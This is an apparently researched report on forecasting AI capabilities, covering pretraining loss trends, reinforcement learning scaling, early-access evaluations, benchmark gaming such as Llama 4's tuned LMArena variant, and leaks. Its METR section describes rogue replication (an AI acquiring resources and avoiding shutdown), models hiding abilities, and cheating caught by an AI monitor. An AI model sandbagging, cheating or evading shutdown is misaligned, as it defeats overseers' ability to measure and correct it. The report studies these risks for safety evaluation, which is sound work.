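Nesov's prediction that the first model on the next large base would be only a small step forward is the hardest to score. GPT-6 Astra's results on several benchmarks were nearly perfect, so they can't be used to measure how far it was ahead of GPT-5.6. OpenAI's models did make a large jump in mathematics. OpenAI had been giving them open problems for more than a year, and groundbreaking results began after it upgraded to the model with a loss of about 0.76. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) guesses from the chart's labels that a major result came from GPT-6.2 Astra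 or an internal model with the same base. If the model behind the jump was the first on its base, Nesov's prediction failed in mathematics. If OpenAI instead produced it through more reinforcement learning on an earlier GPT-6 base, the jump would be an example of the mechanism Nesov described.

### Problems with the loss figures

Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the chart may not correct for the new tokenizer that OpenAI introduced with GPT-4o. Loss is an average per token, so it depends on how the tokenizer splits the text. Suppose one tokenizer splits a file into 1,000 tokens and another into 900. Two models that predict the whole file equally well could have losses of 0.91 and 1.01, because the second model's loss is the same total averaged over fewer tokens.

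If this affected GPT-4o, its base was better than 0.904 suggests, and pretraining stalled less between 2023 and 2025 than the chart implies. Dividing by the number of characters instead would solve the problem. The problem shouldn't affect comparisons between later models, including GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, if they all use GPT-4o's tokenizer.

The evaluation set is also small, as OpenAI admits. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement, though Mowshowitz doubts it. All the models predicted the same text, so some of the random error cancels out when comparing them. But a small set of one company's code may not represent text in general. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) mentions the amount of code in the training data as one thing developers adjust. A base trained on more code could have a lower loss on this set without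 being any better at history or law.

When OpenAI published its figures, its main competitors had published no comparable ones. Kaplan published Anthropic's curve on December 4, but the two companies' results still aren't on the same scale. Microsoft's test on OpenAI's dataset is closer to a fair comparison because the text is the same. Even so, PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Microsoft's AI chief said companies' scores weren't directly comparable. Raschka would also like to see loss plotted against training compute. That would help show how much of the improvement came from bigger training runs and how much from better methods.

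### A sevenfold faster fall

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, fits two connected straight lines to OpenAI's figures. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. The fit excludes an unreleased internal model.

Most of the improvement in the slow period came early, between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. From GPT-4 in March 2023 to o3 in April 2025, the loss fell by only 0.008, and GPT-4.5 was the main exception. The factor of seven therefore compares the recent pace with an average over a period that combines one large drop with a long flat stretch.

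gw argues that the jump needs no special explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described GPT-5.5's base as two years of research coming together. Once the company had fixed its problems, it could apply all that research at once and use computing power that had become available in the meantime. According to Free Press Journal, OpenAI's own explanation is similar: mainly long-term investment in research and compute, and only partly automation. But OpenAI also says that AI contributed meaningfully to the design of its latest models, so the fast pace might continue after the backlog runs out.

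Forecasts of the next base depend heavily on what explains the jump. At the new pace, going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take less than five months. If the backlog explains the jump, the average pace since GPT-4, about 0.04 a year, may be a better guide. At that pace, the same improvement would take about a year and a half.

Even a perfect forecast of the next base model's loss wouldn't reveal which abilities it will have. GPT-3.5 could hold a conversation, GPT-4 could make good use of step-by-step reasoning, and the base models with a loss below 0.8 brought breakthroughs in mathematics and cybersecurity. OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki concedes that this pattern wasn't clear in advance. He expects more new abilities to appear as the loss falls from 0.70 to 0.68, but says that OpenAI doesn't know what they will be and may not be testing for them.

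The size of the fall is also hard to interpret, because nobody knows the floor, the lowest loss a model could reach. According to Mint's *Explained*, Pachocki expects that near the floor, smaller reductions in loss will mean larger gains in intelligence. If the floor were 0.60, a fall from 0.91 to 0.86 would remove about a sixth of the avoidable loss, while an equal fall from 0.70 to 0.65 would remove half.

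### How far can reinforcement learning take one base?

Reinforcement learning can greatly improve a model's capabilities without any change in pretraining loss. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of the 22-point gap between GPT-4o and o3 on Anthropic's capability index to reinforcement learning. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also have nearly equal losses, but their scores rise from 130 to 133 and then 140.

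OpenAI's gains shrank from 15.5 points with its first reasoning model, o1, to 6.5 points with its second, o3. When OpenAI released o3, it said it had increased both training compute and reasoning at answer time by about ten times. If the relationship stayed the same, another 6.5 points might have required another tenfold increase.

A large public study gives a formula for these diminishing returns. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), Devvrit Khatri, Lovish Madaan and colleagues used more than 400,000 hours of processor time to compare training recipes. They found that the pass rate usually follows an S-shaped curve:

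$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A-R_0}{1+(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning and R_0 is the pass rate at the start. A is the ceiling on the pass rate, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its possible gain, and B controls how steeply the curve rises. In the largest run, which took 100,000 processor hours, a curve fitted to the first half predicted the second half well.

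A hypothetical model starts at 40% and has a ceiling of 85%, with B equal to 1. It scores 62.5% at C_mid, 76% at four times that compute, and 82% at sixteen times. If GPT-5.5 was near the beginning of such a curve, Nesov was right to expect a lot more from its base.

However, the ceiling is hard to estimate from early results. Suppose a second model also starts at 40% and reaches 62.5% with the same compute, but has a ceiling of 100%. With a quarter of that compute, the first model would have scored 49% and the second 48%, a difference that could easily be noise. With sixteen times the original compute, they would score 82% and 94%. Outsiders have even less information, because companies seldom publish how much reinforcement learning each release received.

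The ceiling also depends on the training recipe. Khatri and colleagues raised it from 52% to 61% by doing one part of the calculation with greater numerical precision. Other changes affected how fast the model improved but hardly changed the ceiling. A company that finds a better recipe can therefore get better performance from an old base than any curve from its earlier models would suggest. Their main tests used new problems similar to the training problems, so the formula doesn't predict performance on unfamiliar kinds of work.

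Microsoft AI designed the reinforcement learning for MAI-Thinking-1 to give steady *log-linear* gains over thousands of steps, meaning each doubling of the steps adds about the same amount. The middle of an S-shaped curve looks almost log-linear too, and a percentage score must eventually level off. Each doubling also costs twice as much as the last. A developer that has spent 1% as much on reinforcement learning as on pretraining can afford several more doublings, but if it already spends equal amounts on both, the next doubling will be very expensive.

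The timing of this growth may explain why companies sped up at different times. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, points out that progress in OpenAI's models became about twice as fast in 2024, while Anthropic's sped up by a similar amount only in late 2025. Large-scale reinforcement learning could have caused both speed-ups, with Anthropic adopting it later. If so, a forecaster should expect one lasting speed-up per company, and a trend line fitted to earlier models will be too low once it happens. But the data are sparse, and AI help with coding could instead explain Anthropic's speed-up.

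### New abilities or fewer mistakes?

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning teaches a model to solve new problems or makes it more reliable at problems it could already sometimes solve. They usually test this by giving models many attempts at each problem. If the chance of success on one attempt is p and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

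$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

A model that solves a problem 2% of the time has an 87% chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts. If reinforcement learning raises that rate to 60%, the new model looks far more capable on a single attempt, but the older model could already usually solve the problem if given 100 attempts.

In 2025 Yang Yue, Zhiqi Chen and colleagues compared open base models with versions trained further with reinforcement learning. The trained versions did better on the first attempt, but the base models caught up and often overtook them when both had many attempts. With 128 attempts at each problem in a quantitative science set, one base model with 32 billion weights scored about 9 percentage points higher than its trained version. Yue and colleagues concluded that the training had made the models more likely to produce correct solutions that they could already reach,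 while some rarer solutions had disappeared.

Lucky guesses are one problem with this test. Answers in the AIME contest are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing has a 63% chance of producing the right answer at least once in 1,000 attempts. Yue and colleagues checked some of the reasoning by hand and found correct solutions to most of the hard problems they examined. But when Xumeng Wen and colleagues counted an AIME attempt only if both the reasoning and the answer were right, the trained model did better at every number of attempts.

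Longer reinforcement learning may also give a different result. Mingjie Liu, Shizhe Diao and colleagues at Nvidia trained a 1.5-billion-weight model for more than 2,000 steps on a wide range of tasks. It learned to solve some puzzles that the starting model had failed on every attempt. The model was small, but the result is a clear exception to the claim that reinforcement learning only improves reliability.

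The two results are compatible. If every attempt at a problem fails, a simple right-or-wrong reward gives the model nothing to learn from on that problem. But the model may learn a method on easier problems and then use it on the hard one. In a 2025 interview, Pachocki also doubted that pretraining and reinforcement learning should count as separate stages, since reasoning models build on what they learned in pretraining (The Decoder, *OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki says there is evidence that AI models discover novel insights*).

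The distinction also matters less for long tasks, because small gains in reliability at each step multiply into a large gain on the whole task. Even if the old model could already do each step, a customer would reasonably say that the new model can do something the old one couldn't.

A forecaster can estimate the next version's score by giving the current model many attempts at each problem, but how to interpret the results depends on what reinforcement learning does. Suppose an invented model, Heron 2, solves 64% of programming problems on one attempt and 88% at least once in 100 attempts. If reinforcement learning only improves reliability, Heron 3, built on the same base, can score at most about 88%. If it also adds abilities, Heron 3 could score higher. Heron 3 actually scores 78%, which fits both views. To tell them apart, the forecaster would have to check whether Heron 3 reliably solves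 any of the 12% of problems that Heron 2 never solved.

The problems that Heron 2 solves 5% or 10% of the time are good candidates for Heron 3's first gains, since training has some successes to build on. But customers can usually test only the released Heron 2, and its reinforcement learning may have suppressed solutions that its base model could still produce. Heron 3 might recover them if its developer goes back to that base, so even on the reliability view, 88% is only an estimate of the ceiling.

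### When evidence about one model counts for another

European regulation allows a developer to rely partly on evidence about an earlier model. Companies can voluntarily follow the EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) to show that they comply with the AI Act, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have signed it. Its safety chapter normally requires independent outside experts to evaluate the most capable models for *systemic risks*, such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks. A company can skip this evaluation for a particular risk if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a suitable reference model.

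The reference model must have been on the market before the chapter was published or have gone through the full risk assessment. In the second case, the company must have found the risks acceptable and sent its report to the EU's AI Office. The company must also know enough about the reference model's design, abilities, behaviour and safeguards. Under the Code, a company is presumed to know enough about its own models. There must be no other reasonable grounds to think that the reference model's risks are unacceptable.

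The new model then has to meet four conditions. The company must not foresee any materially different way for the risk to arise. The new model must score no higher than the reference model on relevant, up-to-date benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin. The company must know of no difference in design, abilities, behaviour, safeguards or access to tools that could foreseeably increase the risk. It must also have no other reasonable grounds to think that the risk has increased. In addition, the company has to leave a safety margin for measurement error and missing information.

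The conditions don't require a shared base, and having one isn't enough to meet them. Heron 3 has the same base as Heron 2, but its programming score has risen from 64% to 78%. If programming skill is relevant to cyberattacks, Heron 3 needs an outside evaluation for that risk. It could still qualify to skip one for biological risks if its scores on those tests haven't risen and it meets the other conditions. A cheaper, weaker version of Heron 3 might qualify to skip both, even with a completely different base.

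## What does early access to an unreleased model reveal?

Early access reveals what one version of a model can do under one set of test conditions. This is usually better evidence than a trend line or a guess about the base model, because someone has run the new model. But developers often keep changing a model until its release, so the released version may be stronger or weaker than the preview suggests.

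### Who gets access, and to what

Independent evaluators see the most. METR had about two weeks with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model that OpenAI released in November 2025. METR received one checkpoint on November 4 and another on November 7, and learned on November 11 that the second was the final version. On November 12, OpenAI warned that a bug might have affected the results. METR collected nearly all its published results after that warning and sent OpenAI a preliminary report two days later. The schedule was tight, because a time-horizon evaluation normally takes at least one to two weeks.

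METR could also read the model's reasoning as it worked. In return, METR signed a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the report. METR understood this review to be a check for trade secrets and says it changed no conclusions as a result. It also warns that OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information.

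Evaluators with early access have the best evidence about an unreleased model, but they usually don't share it before the release, so it seldom helps the public to forecast. METR, for example, publishes a model's time horizon only once the model is public.

Government institutes test mainly for dangerous abilities. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has run attack simulations on several companies' models, and it can see things that customers can't. For one set of tests that included Claude Mythos 5, it switched off the developers' safeguards against hacking. But AISI needs the developer's cooperation to test a model before release. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reported in September 2026 that Anthropic had withheld a newer model from the institute.

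Early access lets customers try the model on their own work. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to about 50 companies at launch, many of them through Project Glasswing, its programme for finding flaws in important software. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, judged the model as good as elite security researchers but said it had found no new kinds of flaw. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*, ten experts at the security company XBOW found that the model missed 42% fewer flaws than Claude Opus 4.6, but that giving an agent based on GPT-5.5 more time was often as good or better, and cheaper. A buyer couldn't have learned that from benchmark scores. However, Mozilla and XBOW tested different things in different ways, so their findings can't be put on a common scale.

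A developer may also invite an outside reviewer to test a model for its announcement. The developer often chooses the settings for these tests, as OpenAI did for o3.

Voters on anonymous leaderboards see the least. LMArena, formerly Chatbot Arena, lets developers enter unreleased models under made-up names. Under its policy, last updated in September 2025, LMArena collects at least 1,000 votes, unless the developer withdraws the model first, then gives the developer the result privately and removes the model (LMArena, 2025). A voter reads a few answers without knowing which company made the model or whether it will ever be released. A few impressive answers are therefore weak evidence about a release, though rumours that "the next GPT" is on the site may be correct.

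### The two versions of Mythos Preview

AISI measures hacking ability partly with *cyber ranges*, simulated computer networks in which a model has to carry out a whole attack by itself. One, The Last Ones, imitates a company network and has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. The other, Cooling Tower, imitates an industrial control system.

AISI published its first results soon after Anthropic announced the model. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. It never completed Cooling Tower.

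AISI had been testing an early checkpoint. It later received a newer one, the version that Anthropic had given its partners at launch, and reported better results in AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

| Model | The Last Ones | Cooling Tower |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, early checkpoint | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview, launch version | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

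With only ten attempts per version, neither improvement is conclusive by itself. The two versions together completed The Last Ones nine times in 20 attempts. If those completions had fallen at random among the attempts, the newer version would have got at least six of them about 18% of the time. By the same reasoning, it would have got all three completions of Cooling Tower about 11% of the time. Both would happen only about 2% of the time, so the newer version probably was better, though the size of the improvement is very uncertain.

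AISI concluded that a later version of the same model can change estimates of what the best AI can do, even without a new release. A forecaster who plots "Mythos Preview" as a single point has to decide which version it represents.

Early-access results also depend on the test conditions. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt on the ranges, and the early version was still improving at that limit, so a customer willing to pay for more might have seen better results. The ranges were also easier than most real targets, because they had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI's shorter, separate tasks had a limit of only 2.5 million tokens. Mythos Preview still succeeded on every attempt at all six tasks that AISI estimated would take over eight hours, so these tests revealed little about how much harder a task it could complete.

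### How the versions got mixed up

For a few weeks, people argued about whether Mythos Preview was better at hacking than GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 and an early version of Mythos Preview both scored 3 of 10 on The Last Ones, so a reader of AISI's first report could fairly conclude that the models were equal. AISI's second report gave equally good grounds for saying that Mythos Preview succeeded twice as often and had also completed an exercise that GPT-5.5 never had.

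Epoch AI found the same problem in other tests. Microsoft's results on a cyber defence benchmark came from the early version, while the published ExploitBench score came from the launch version. The sceptics had often described the early version correctly, but Anthropic's partners were using the launch version.

The same confusion affected the forecast of Mythos Preview's time horizon from Anthropic's capability index. The forecast was for the launch version, but METR had measured a version from February or March. METR's 80% figure was 3.1 hours, against a forecast of 5.5, and *Predicting Opus 4.8's Time Horizon from its AECI* says some readers seem to have concluded from this that the model was a smaller jump than expected.

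METR's result can't show that unless we know how much the two versions differed. For the original forecast to be right, the launch version would have to be three or four points better on the index. That is about three months of progress at Anthropic's earlier pace, though the versions were only a month or two apart. It would be a large improvement, but AISI's results make it believable. METR labelled its measurement "early", and readers who copied the number without that label omitted the warning that it might not apply to the launch version.

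### A preview that did better than the release

Mythos Preview got better between the early test and the launch. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 is the best-known case of the opposite.

In December 2024, OpenAI invited the nonprofit ARC Prize to test a preview of o3 on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles that people find easy. GPT-4o had scored 5%. At OpenAI's direction, ARC Prize tested o3 with 6 and with 1,024 samples, or separate attempts, per puzzle. It scored 75.7% with 6 samples and 87.5% with 1,024. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) called the results a genuine breakthrough and said that everyone would need to update their intuitions about AI.

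OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, and ARC Prize tested it on the same 100 private puzzles.

| Version and setting | Score on ARC-AGI-1 |
|---|---|
| Preview, 6 samples per puzzle | 75.7% |
| Preview, 1,024 samples per puzzle | 87.5% |
| Released o3, low reasoning | 41% |
| Released o3, medium reasoning | 53% |
| Released o3, high reasoning | too few answers to score |

A forecast based on even the preview's cheaper result would have been 23 points too high for the released model at medium reasoning. Seven puzzles got no answer at that setting, and ARC Prize counted them as wrong, but the score would have been only 60% even if all seven had been right.

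With reasoning set to high, the model mostly failed to respond or ran out of time. It answered 37 puzzles and got about 30 (82%) right. Its true score could have been anywhere from 30% to 93%, depending on how it would have done on the rest. The true score is probably below 82%, because the puzzles it answered first tended to be easier.

ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) lists several reasons for the gap. OpenAI confirmed that the released o3 was a different model, which could take in images and was further trained for chat and other products. The released o3 also had less computing power for each answer. The preview had used about 335,000 tokens per puzzle at the cheaper setting and 57 million at the expensive one. By ARC Prize's later price estimates, these settings cost about $26 and $4,560 per puzzle, compared with roughly $5 for a person.

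OpenAI had also trained the preview on 75% of the benchmark's public training puzzles, but it didn't train the released model on them directly. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much each change contributed, because they all happened at once. ARC Prize had wanted to test a version of the preview that hadn't seen the puzzles, which would have isolated the effect of that training, but it had not yet done so as of its December report.

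The December scores still showed what OpenAI could do on these puzzles with a large budget and relevant training. ARC Prize published the number of samples, the costs and the detail about the training data, so a careful reader could have seen the warning signs. But no outsider could have known in December that OpenAI would release a different model under the same name.

### Llama 4 and the best of many variants

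When Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, it advertised an LMArena score of 1417 for the larger one, Maverick, which put it in second place. But Interconnects' *Llama 4* pointed out that Meta's announcement attributed the score to an "experimental chat version", which was not the model people could download.

LMArena then published more than 2,000 of the comparisons. The experimental version wrote longer answers with more formatting and many emoticons. Its rank fell from second to fifth once LMArena adjusted for style. The standard version ranked 32nd a week after the launch, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). LMArena said that Meta should have made clearer that it had customised the experimental version to please human voters.

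Meta's head of generative AI blamed the models' uneven quality on early technical problems at the companies hosting them, and denied that Meta had trained on test questions. But Yann LeCun, who was leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, said in an interview that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*.

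Maverick's advertised score came from a different version, but the released model's 32nd place was also misleading, because it made a decent model look weak. Scores on LMArena are close together, and some older models ranked above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which many programmers preferred. On Artificial Analysis's index of seven standard tests, the released Maverick scored higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

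*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) counted 27 private models that Meta tested on LMArena in the month before the Llama 4 release. It counted 10 from Google over a slightly longer period and none from university labs. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, whose models compete on the same leaderboard, and they acknowledge this. They couldn't see the private models' final scores, so they don't know how Meta used them.

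Testing many versions and publishing the best score gives too high a result, even if all the versions are equally good. On the usual scale for LMArena's chess-style ratings, the chance that voters prefer model A to model B is

$$P(\text{A wins}) = \frac{1}{1+10^{(s_B-s_A)/400}}$$

where s_A and s_B are their scores. A lead of 100 points means that A wins about 64% of the time. But each score is an estimate from a limited number of votes, so some versions will be lucky. If the error has a standard deviation of 10 points, the best of 2 identical models will on average score about 6 points too high, the best of 10 about 15 points, and the best of 27 about 20.

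Singh and colleagues tried this on the real site by entering the same Cohere model twice under different names. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so the gap is unsurprising. The team also entered two different versions of a larger model, both serious candidates for release. Those scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

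Luck of this kind probably can't explain most of Maverick's 30-place fall. A difference of 20 points would move a model about five places if the rankings near the top were as crowded as they were around Cohere's models. Most of the gap presumably came from customising the model for voters, and more votes wouldn't close it because the two versions really were different.

LMArena's later policy partly addresses both problems. LMArena now lists only models that the public can use, which would exclude a version like Meta's. It also marks a score as preliminary until enough people have voted after the release, and those new votes should remove most of the luck. But developers may still test several versions in private, so a forecaster who spots a promising anonymous model cannot tell whether it is the future release or one of two dozen rejected candidates.

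### What METR concluded about the models after GPT-5

Pre-release tests usually cover only the model being tested. When METR evaluated GPT-5 in the summer of 2025, it also considered the models that OpenAI might build next, because a company can use a powerful model internally for months before releasing it, and a test shortly before release may come too late.

METR considered two dangers in particular. One was AI that makes AI researchers more than ten times as fast. The other was AI that can obtain money and computers for itself, keep them and avoid being shut down, which METR calls rogue replication. It concluded that neither GPT-5 nor further incremental development was likely to pose either danger. It defined incremental development as any improvement no larger than the one from o3 to GPT-5, as long as OpenAI made no important change to the model's design or to what it could access.

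The safety margin was therefore one more jump of the same size, which could last a year or only two months depending on how fast OpenAI worked. METR later saw that the definition of an incremental improvement was also close to circular. If the next model was dangerous because it was much better, it would not count as an incremental improvement, and METR's conclusion would still technically be right. Such a guarantee would be of little use to a government trying to prepare.

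A test can also underestimate a model. The model might have learned to hide its abilities, or its developer might have internal tools that make it far more capable. To reduce this risk, METR had another AI model review GPT-5's reasoning. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), the review helped METR conclude that GPT-5 was probably not underperforming on purpose, and also caught many cases of cheating.

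METR's *assurance checklist* is a list of questions for OpenAI about things that only the developer knows. METR used it again for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max three months later and published a summary of the answers.

| What METR needed to be true | What OpenAI told METR |
|---|---|
| Training had not made the test results misleading | OpenAI had not suppressed the relevant abilities, or directly trained the model to hide bad intentions in its reasoning |
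| The model was not suddenly much better at deceiving testers | Its abilities fitted the trend expected from the growth in training compute |
| The results agreed with what OpenAI knew | OpenAI knew of no contrary evidence and had shared any tool or technique known to improve performance drastically |
| The model had no easy way to sabotage evidence or security at OpenAI | OpenAI did not rely on it for critical safety work, and people oversaw any security-critical task |
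| METR's assumptions about future progress were reasonable | OpenAI shared confidential information about them |

These answers provide information that no amount of testing could, but METR assumed they were true without verifying them. The last answer is the most relevant to forecasting and the one the public knows least about.

### How far ahead METR could see

For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR replaced the undated margin with a six-month period. The model's 50% time horizon was 2 hours 42 minutes, up from 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5, an increase in line with earlier progress. METR then worked out how good OpenAI's models could become if that progress continued.

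METR resampled its past results many times, each time estimating how fast the horizons of OpenAI's models had grown and how good the current model was. It also moved the starting date back by 60 days, in case OpenAI had already been using equally good models internally for that long. If horizons double every four months, this step alone raises the forecast by about 40%. For each future date, METR then took the horizon that 97.5% of the resampled forecasts stayed below.

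The worst case was 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. Much of the gap between that and 2 hours 42 minutes came from uncertainty about the starting point, since the current model's interval already went up to 5 hours 50 minutes. METR thought most reasonable versions of this calculation would stay below 20 hours, which it still considered too low for either danger, but it said it couldn't rule out a breakthrough or an unusually large increase in compute.

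Progress used up these margins quickly. On METR's newer, larger task set, GPT-5's horizon is 203 minutes. Six months after GPT-5 came out, Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours, about 3.5 times as long. That is a bigger jump than the one from o3 to GPT-5. GPT-5's horizon was 3.4 times that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and o3 was already better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so GPT-5's gain over o3 was smaller than 3.4 times. If Opus 4.6 had been OpenAI's model, METR's original conclusion would no longer have covered it.

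The six-month worst case is harder to check because METR made it with the older tasks. Switching to the newer tasks raised GPT-5's time horizon by about half. If the switch would have raised the worst case by the same proportion, later results should be compared with about 20 hours. Opus 4.6 was well below that. The early Mythos Preview may have been above it, since its horizon was 16 hours or more, with an interval reaching 55. But both are Anthropic models, and METR had extrapolated only from OpenAI's. The most useful comparison would be GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released within the six months. When METR added Mythos Preview in May, it still hadn't published a time horizon for GPT-5.5.

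METR's conclusion about danger had more room for error than its forecast of the time horizon. Agents usually do worse in messy real work than on well-defined test tasks. METR mentions agents that could finish hour-long programming tasks but made disastrous mistakes when stocking a vending machine or organising a party. It also argued that speeding up researchers tenfold would require almost complete automation of their engineering work, because checking AI-written code in detail can take more than a tenth of the time needed to write it. A year later, METR estimated that the pace of progress in Anthropic's models had roughly doubled. That estimate measures something different, but it gives no sign that anyone had come close to a tenfold speed-up within the six months METR considered.

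The GPT-5 evaluation also changed what METR wanted to test. METR's *Progress Report September-November 2025* (2025) describes a plan to regularly assess each AI company as a whole, using information from the company as well as tests of its best models. This approach is better suited to forecasting a company's next model, which depends on plans and unreleased work that no test of the current model can uncover.

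## What have leaks and insider reports got right and wrong?

Since 2024, leaks and press reports about unreleased AI models have usually been right that a model existed. They have been right much less consistently about when it would come out, and many of their claims about its abilities were too vague to test. Reports can be checked only if the developer later released or described the model, so claims about models still in internal use, such as those in Axios's November 2026 report on employees' safety fears, can't be checked yet.

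### GPT-5, expected in the summer of 2024

In March 2024, Business Insider reported that OpenAI would release GPT-5 around the middle of the year, citing two unnamed people familiar with the company. A chief executive who had seen a demonstration called the model "materially better", according to CGTN's *OpenAI reportedly to launch 'materially better' GPT-5 in mid-2024* (2024). OpenAI had tailored the demonstration to the executive's company and hinted at further abilities, such as using AI agents to carry out tasks.

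The investor David Sacks said on the *All-In* podcast on April 26, 2024 that GPT-5 was supposedly amazing and would come out "any day, week or month". All-In Predictions (2025), a website that grades forecasts made on the podcast, marked this one wrong. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, about a year later than Business Insider's sources expected and more than 15 months after Sacks spoke.

The sources may have described OpenAI's plan accurately. The Decoder's *GPT-5, reportedly coming this summer, is "materially better" than GPT-4* reported that the model was still in training, so the plan had plenty of time to change. It isn't clear which model the chief executive saw. The Decoder's *OpenAI prepares to launch GPT-5, but big leaps are unlikely* cited The Information's sources as saying that, as late as June 2025, OpenAI had nothing in development that it considered strong enough to call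 GPT-5. If so, the demonstration probably used a different model. Sacks may have heard about GPT-4o, which OpenAI released the following month.

The GPT-5 that finally came out was much better than GPT-4. But almost any successor would have been "materially better", so that description was of very little use to a forecaster.

Just before GPT-5 launched, The Information's sources were right that it was close but probably too pessimistic about how good it would be. They expected a much smaller improvement over GPT-4 than GPT-4 had been over GPT-3. But measured by METR's time horizons, the two improvements were similar in size. Many users were still disappointed, as Futurism's *AGI in the Sky* reports. They were probably comparing GPT-5 with o3, which was only four months old, and with the expectations that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had raised.

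### Orion and the "scaling wall"

OpenAI had originally developed another model, code-named Orion, as the successor to GPT-4o. In the autumn of 2024, The Verge reported from unnamed sources that OpenAI planned to release Orion in December. The Decoder reported that Altman called the story "fake news" and "random fantasy". OpenAI did release Orion, as GPT-4.5, in February 2025. Altman's denial was right if he meant only the December date, but it misled anyone who took it to mean that Orion didn't exist.

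In November 2024, The Information's sources said that Orion improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3, and that it wasn't consistently better at programming, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new "Orion" model reportedly shows small gains over GPT-4*. Two unnamed people then told Bloomberg, in a story that NDTV republished, that Orion had so far been a smaller step than the one from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. Windows Central relayed Bloomberg's report that Orion was in post-training and due early in 2025.

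The timetable was right. OpenAI's later figures also support the comparison, since pretraining loss fell almost three times as much from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 as from GPT-4o to GPT-4.5. Some other claims can't be checked. Bloomberg's sources said Orion had missed OpenAI's own performance target, but outsiders don't know what that target was. They also said it had struggled with unfamiliar coding questions in late summer, but that version was unfinished.

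The Decoder was too harsh when it summarized Orion, later released as GPT-4.5, as barely outperforming GPT-4. GPT-4.5 came out about nine months after GPT-4o, and its lead over GPT-4o on Anthropic's capability index equaled about nine months of progress at the pace of Anthropic's trend before Mythos Preview.

The reports also contributed to a much broader claim, that AI progress was running out. The Information had written, fairly carefully, that the basic models behind products like ChatGPT seemed to be improving more slowly and that OpenAI was developing other techniques to compensate. The newsletter Platformer headlined its piece *AI companies hit a scaling wall* and quoted Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who had left to start a rival company, as telling Reuters that the gains from larger pretraining runs had levelled off.

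This was a roughly accurate description of OpenAI's pretraining, where losses hardly improved between GPT-4 and o3, apart from GPT-4.5. But it was badly wrong as a forecast of AI progress, because models could now also improve by using more computation when they answer. Adam, an OpenAI employee who posts as Adam.GPT, made this point in a November 10 reply that Marketing AI Institute reproduced, and reasoning models such as o3 soon confirmed it.

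The top model also changed more often. GPT-4 led Epoch AI's index for about a year, but Epoch AI found that no later model led for much longer than three months. Most of Epoch AI's measures of progress also sped up around the time reasoning models arrived, which suggests that closer competition wasn't the only reason for the frequent changes. The problem with pretraining was also temporary. Google credited better pretraining for part of Gemini 3's success in November 2025, and OpenAI's losses began to fall much faster in 2026.

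### Shallotpeat, Garlic and Spud

Gemini 3 prompted the next set of leaks. In November 2025, The Information described a memo in which Altman warned staff of "rough vibes" ahead. OpenAI was working on a model code-named Shallotpeat, which a person familiar with the matter said was meant to fix bugs in pretraining. The Decoder suggested the name was a joke about difficult ground, since shallots grow badly in peat.

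On December 2, The Information reported on another model, Garlic, citing one person who knew what OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, had told colleagues the week before. Chen had said that Garlic did well against Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5 on coding and reasoning in OpenAI's own tests, and that the company wanted to release a version as soon as possible. The Information guessed that OpenAI would release it as GPT-5.2 or GPT-5.5 by early 2026.

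*OpenAI Reportedly Develops 'Garlic' Model as CEO Declares 'Code Red' Against Google* (Sun, 2025) summarised more details. Garlic used fixes that OpenAI had worked out while developing Shallotpeat. It fit knowledge that had previously needed a much larger model into a smaller one. It still needed post-training and safety tests, and OpenAI had already started on something bigger. Altman had also told staff on December 1 that a new reasoning model would come out the following week.

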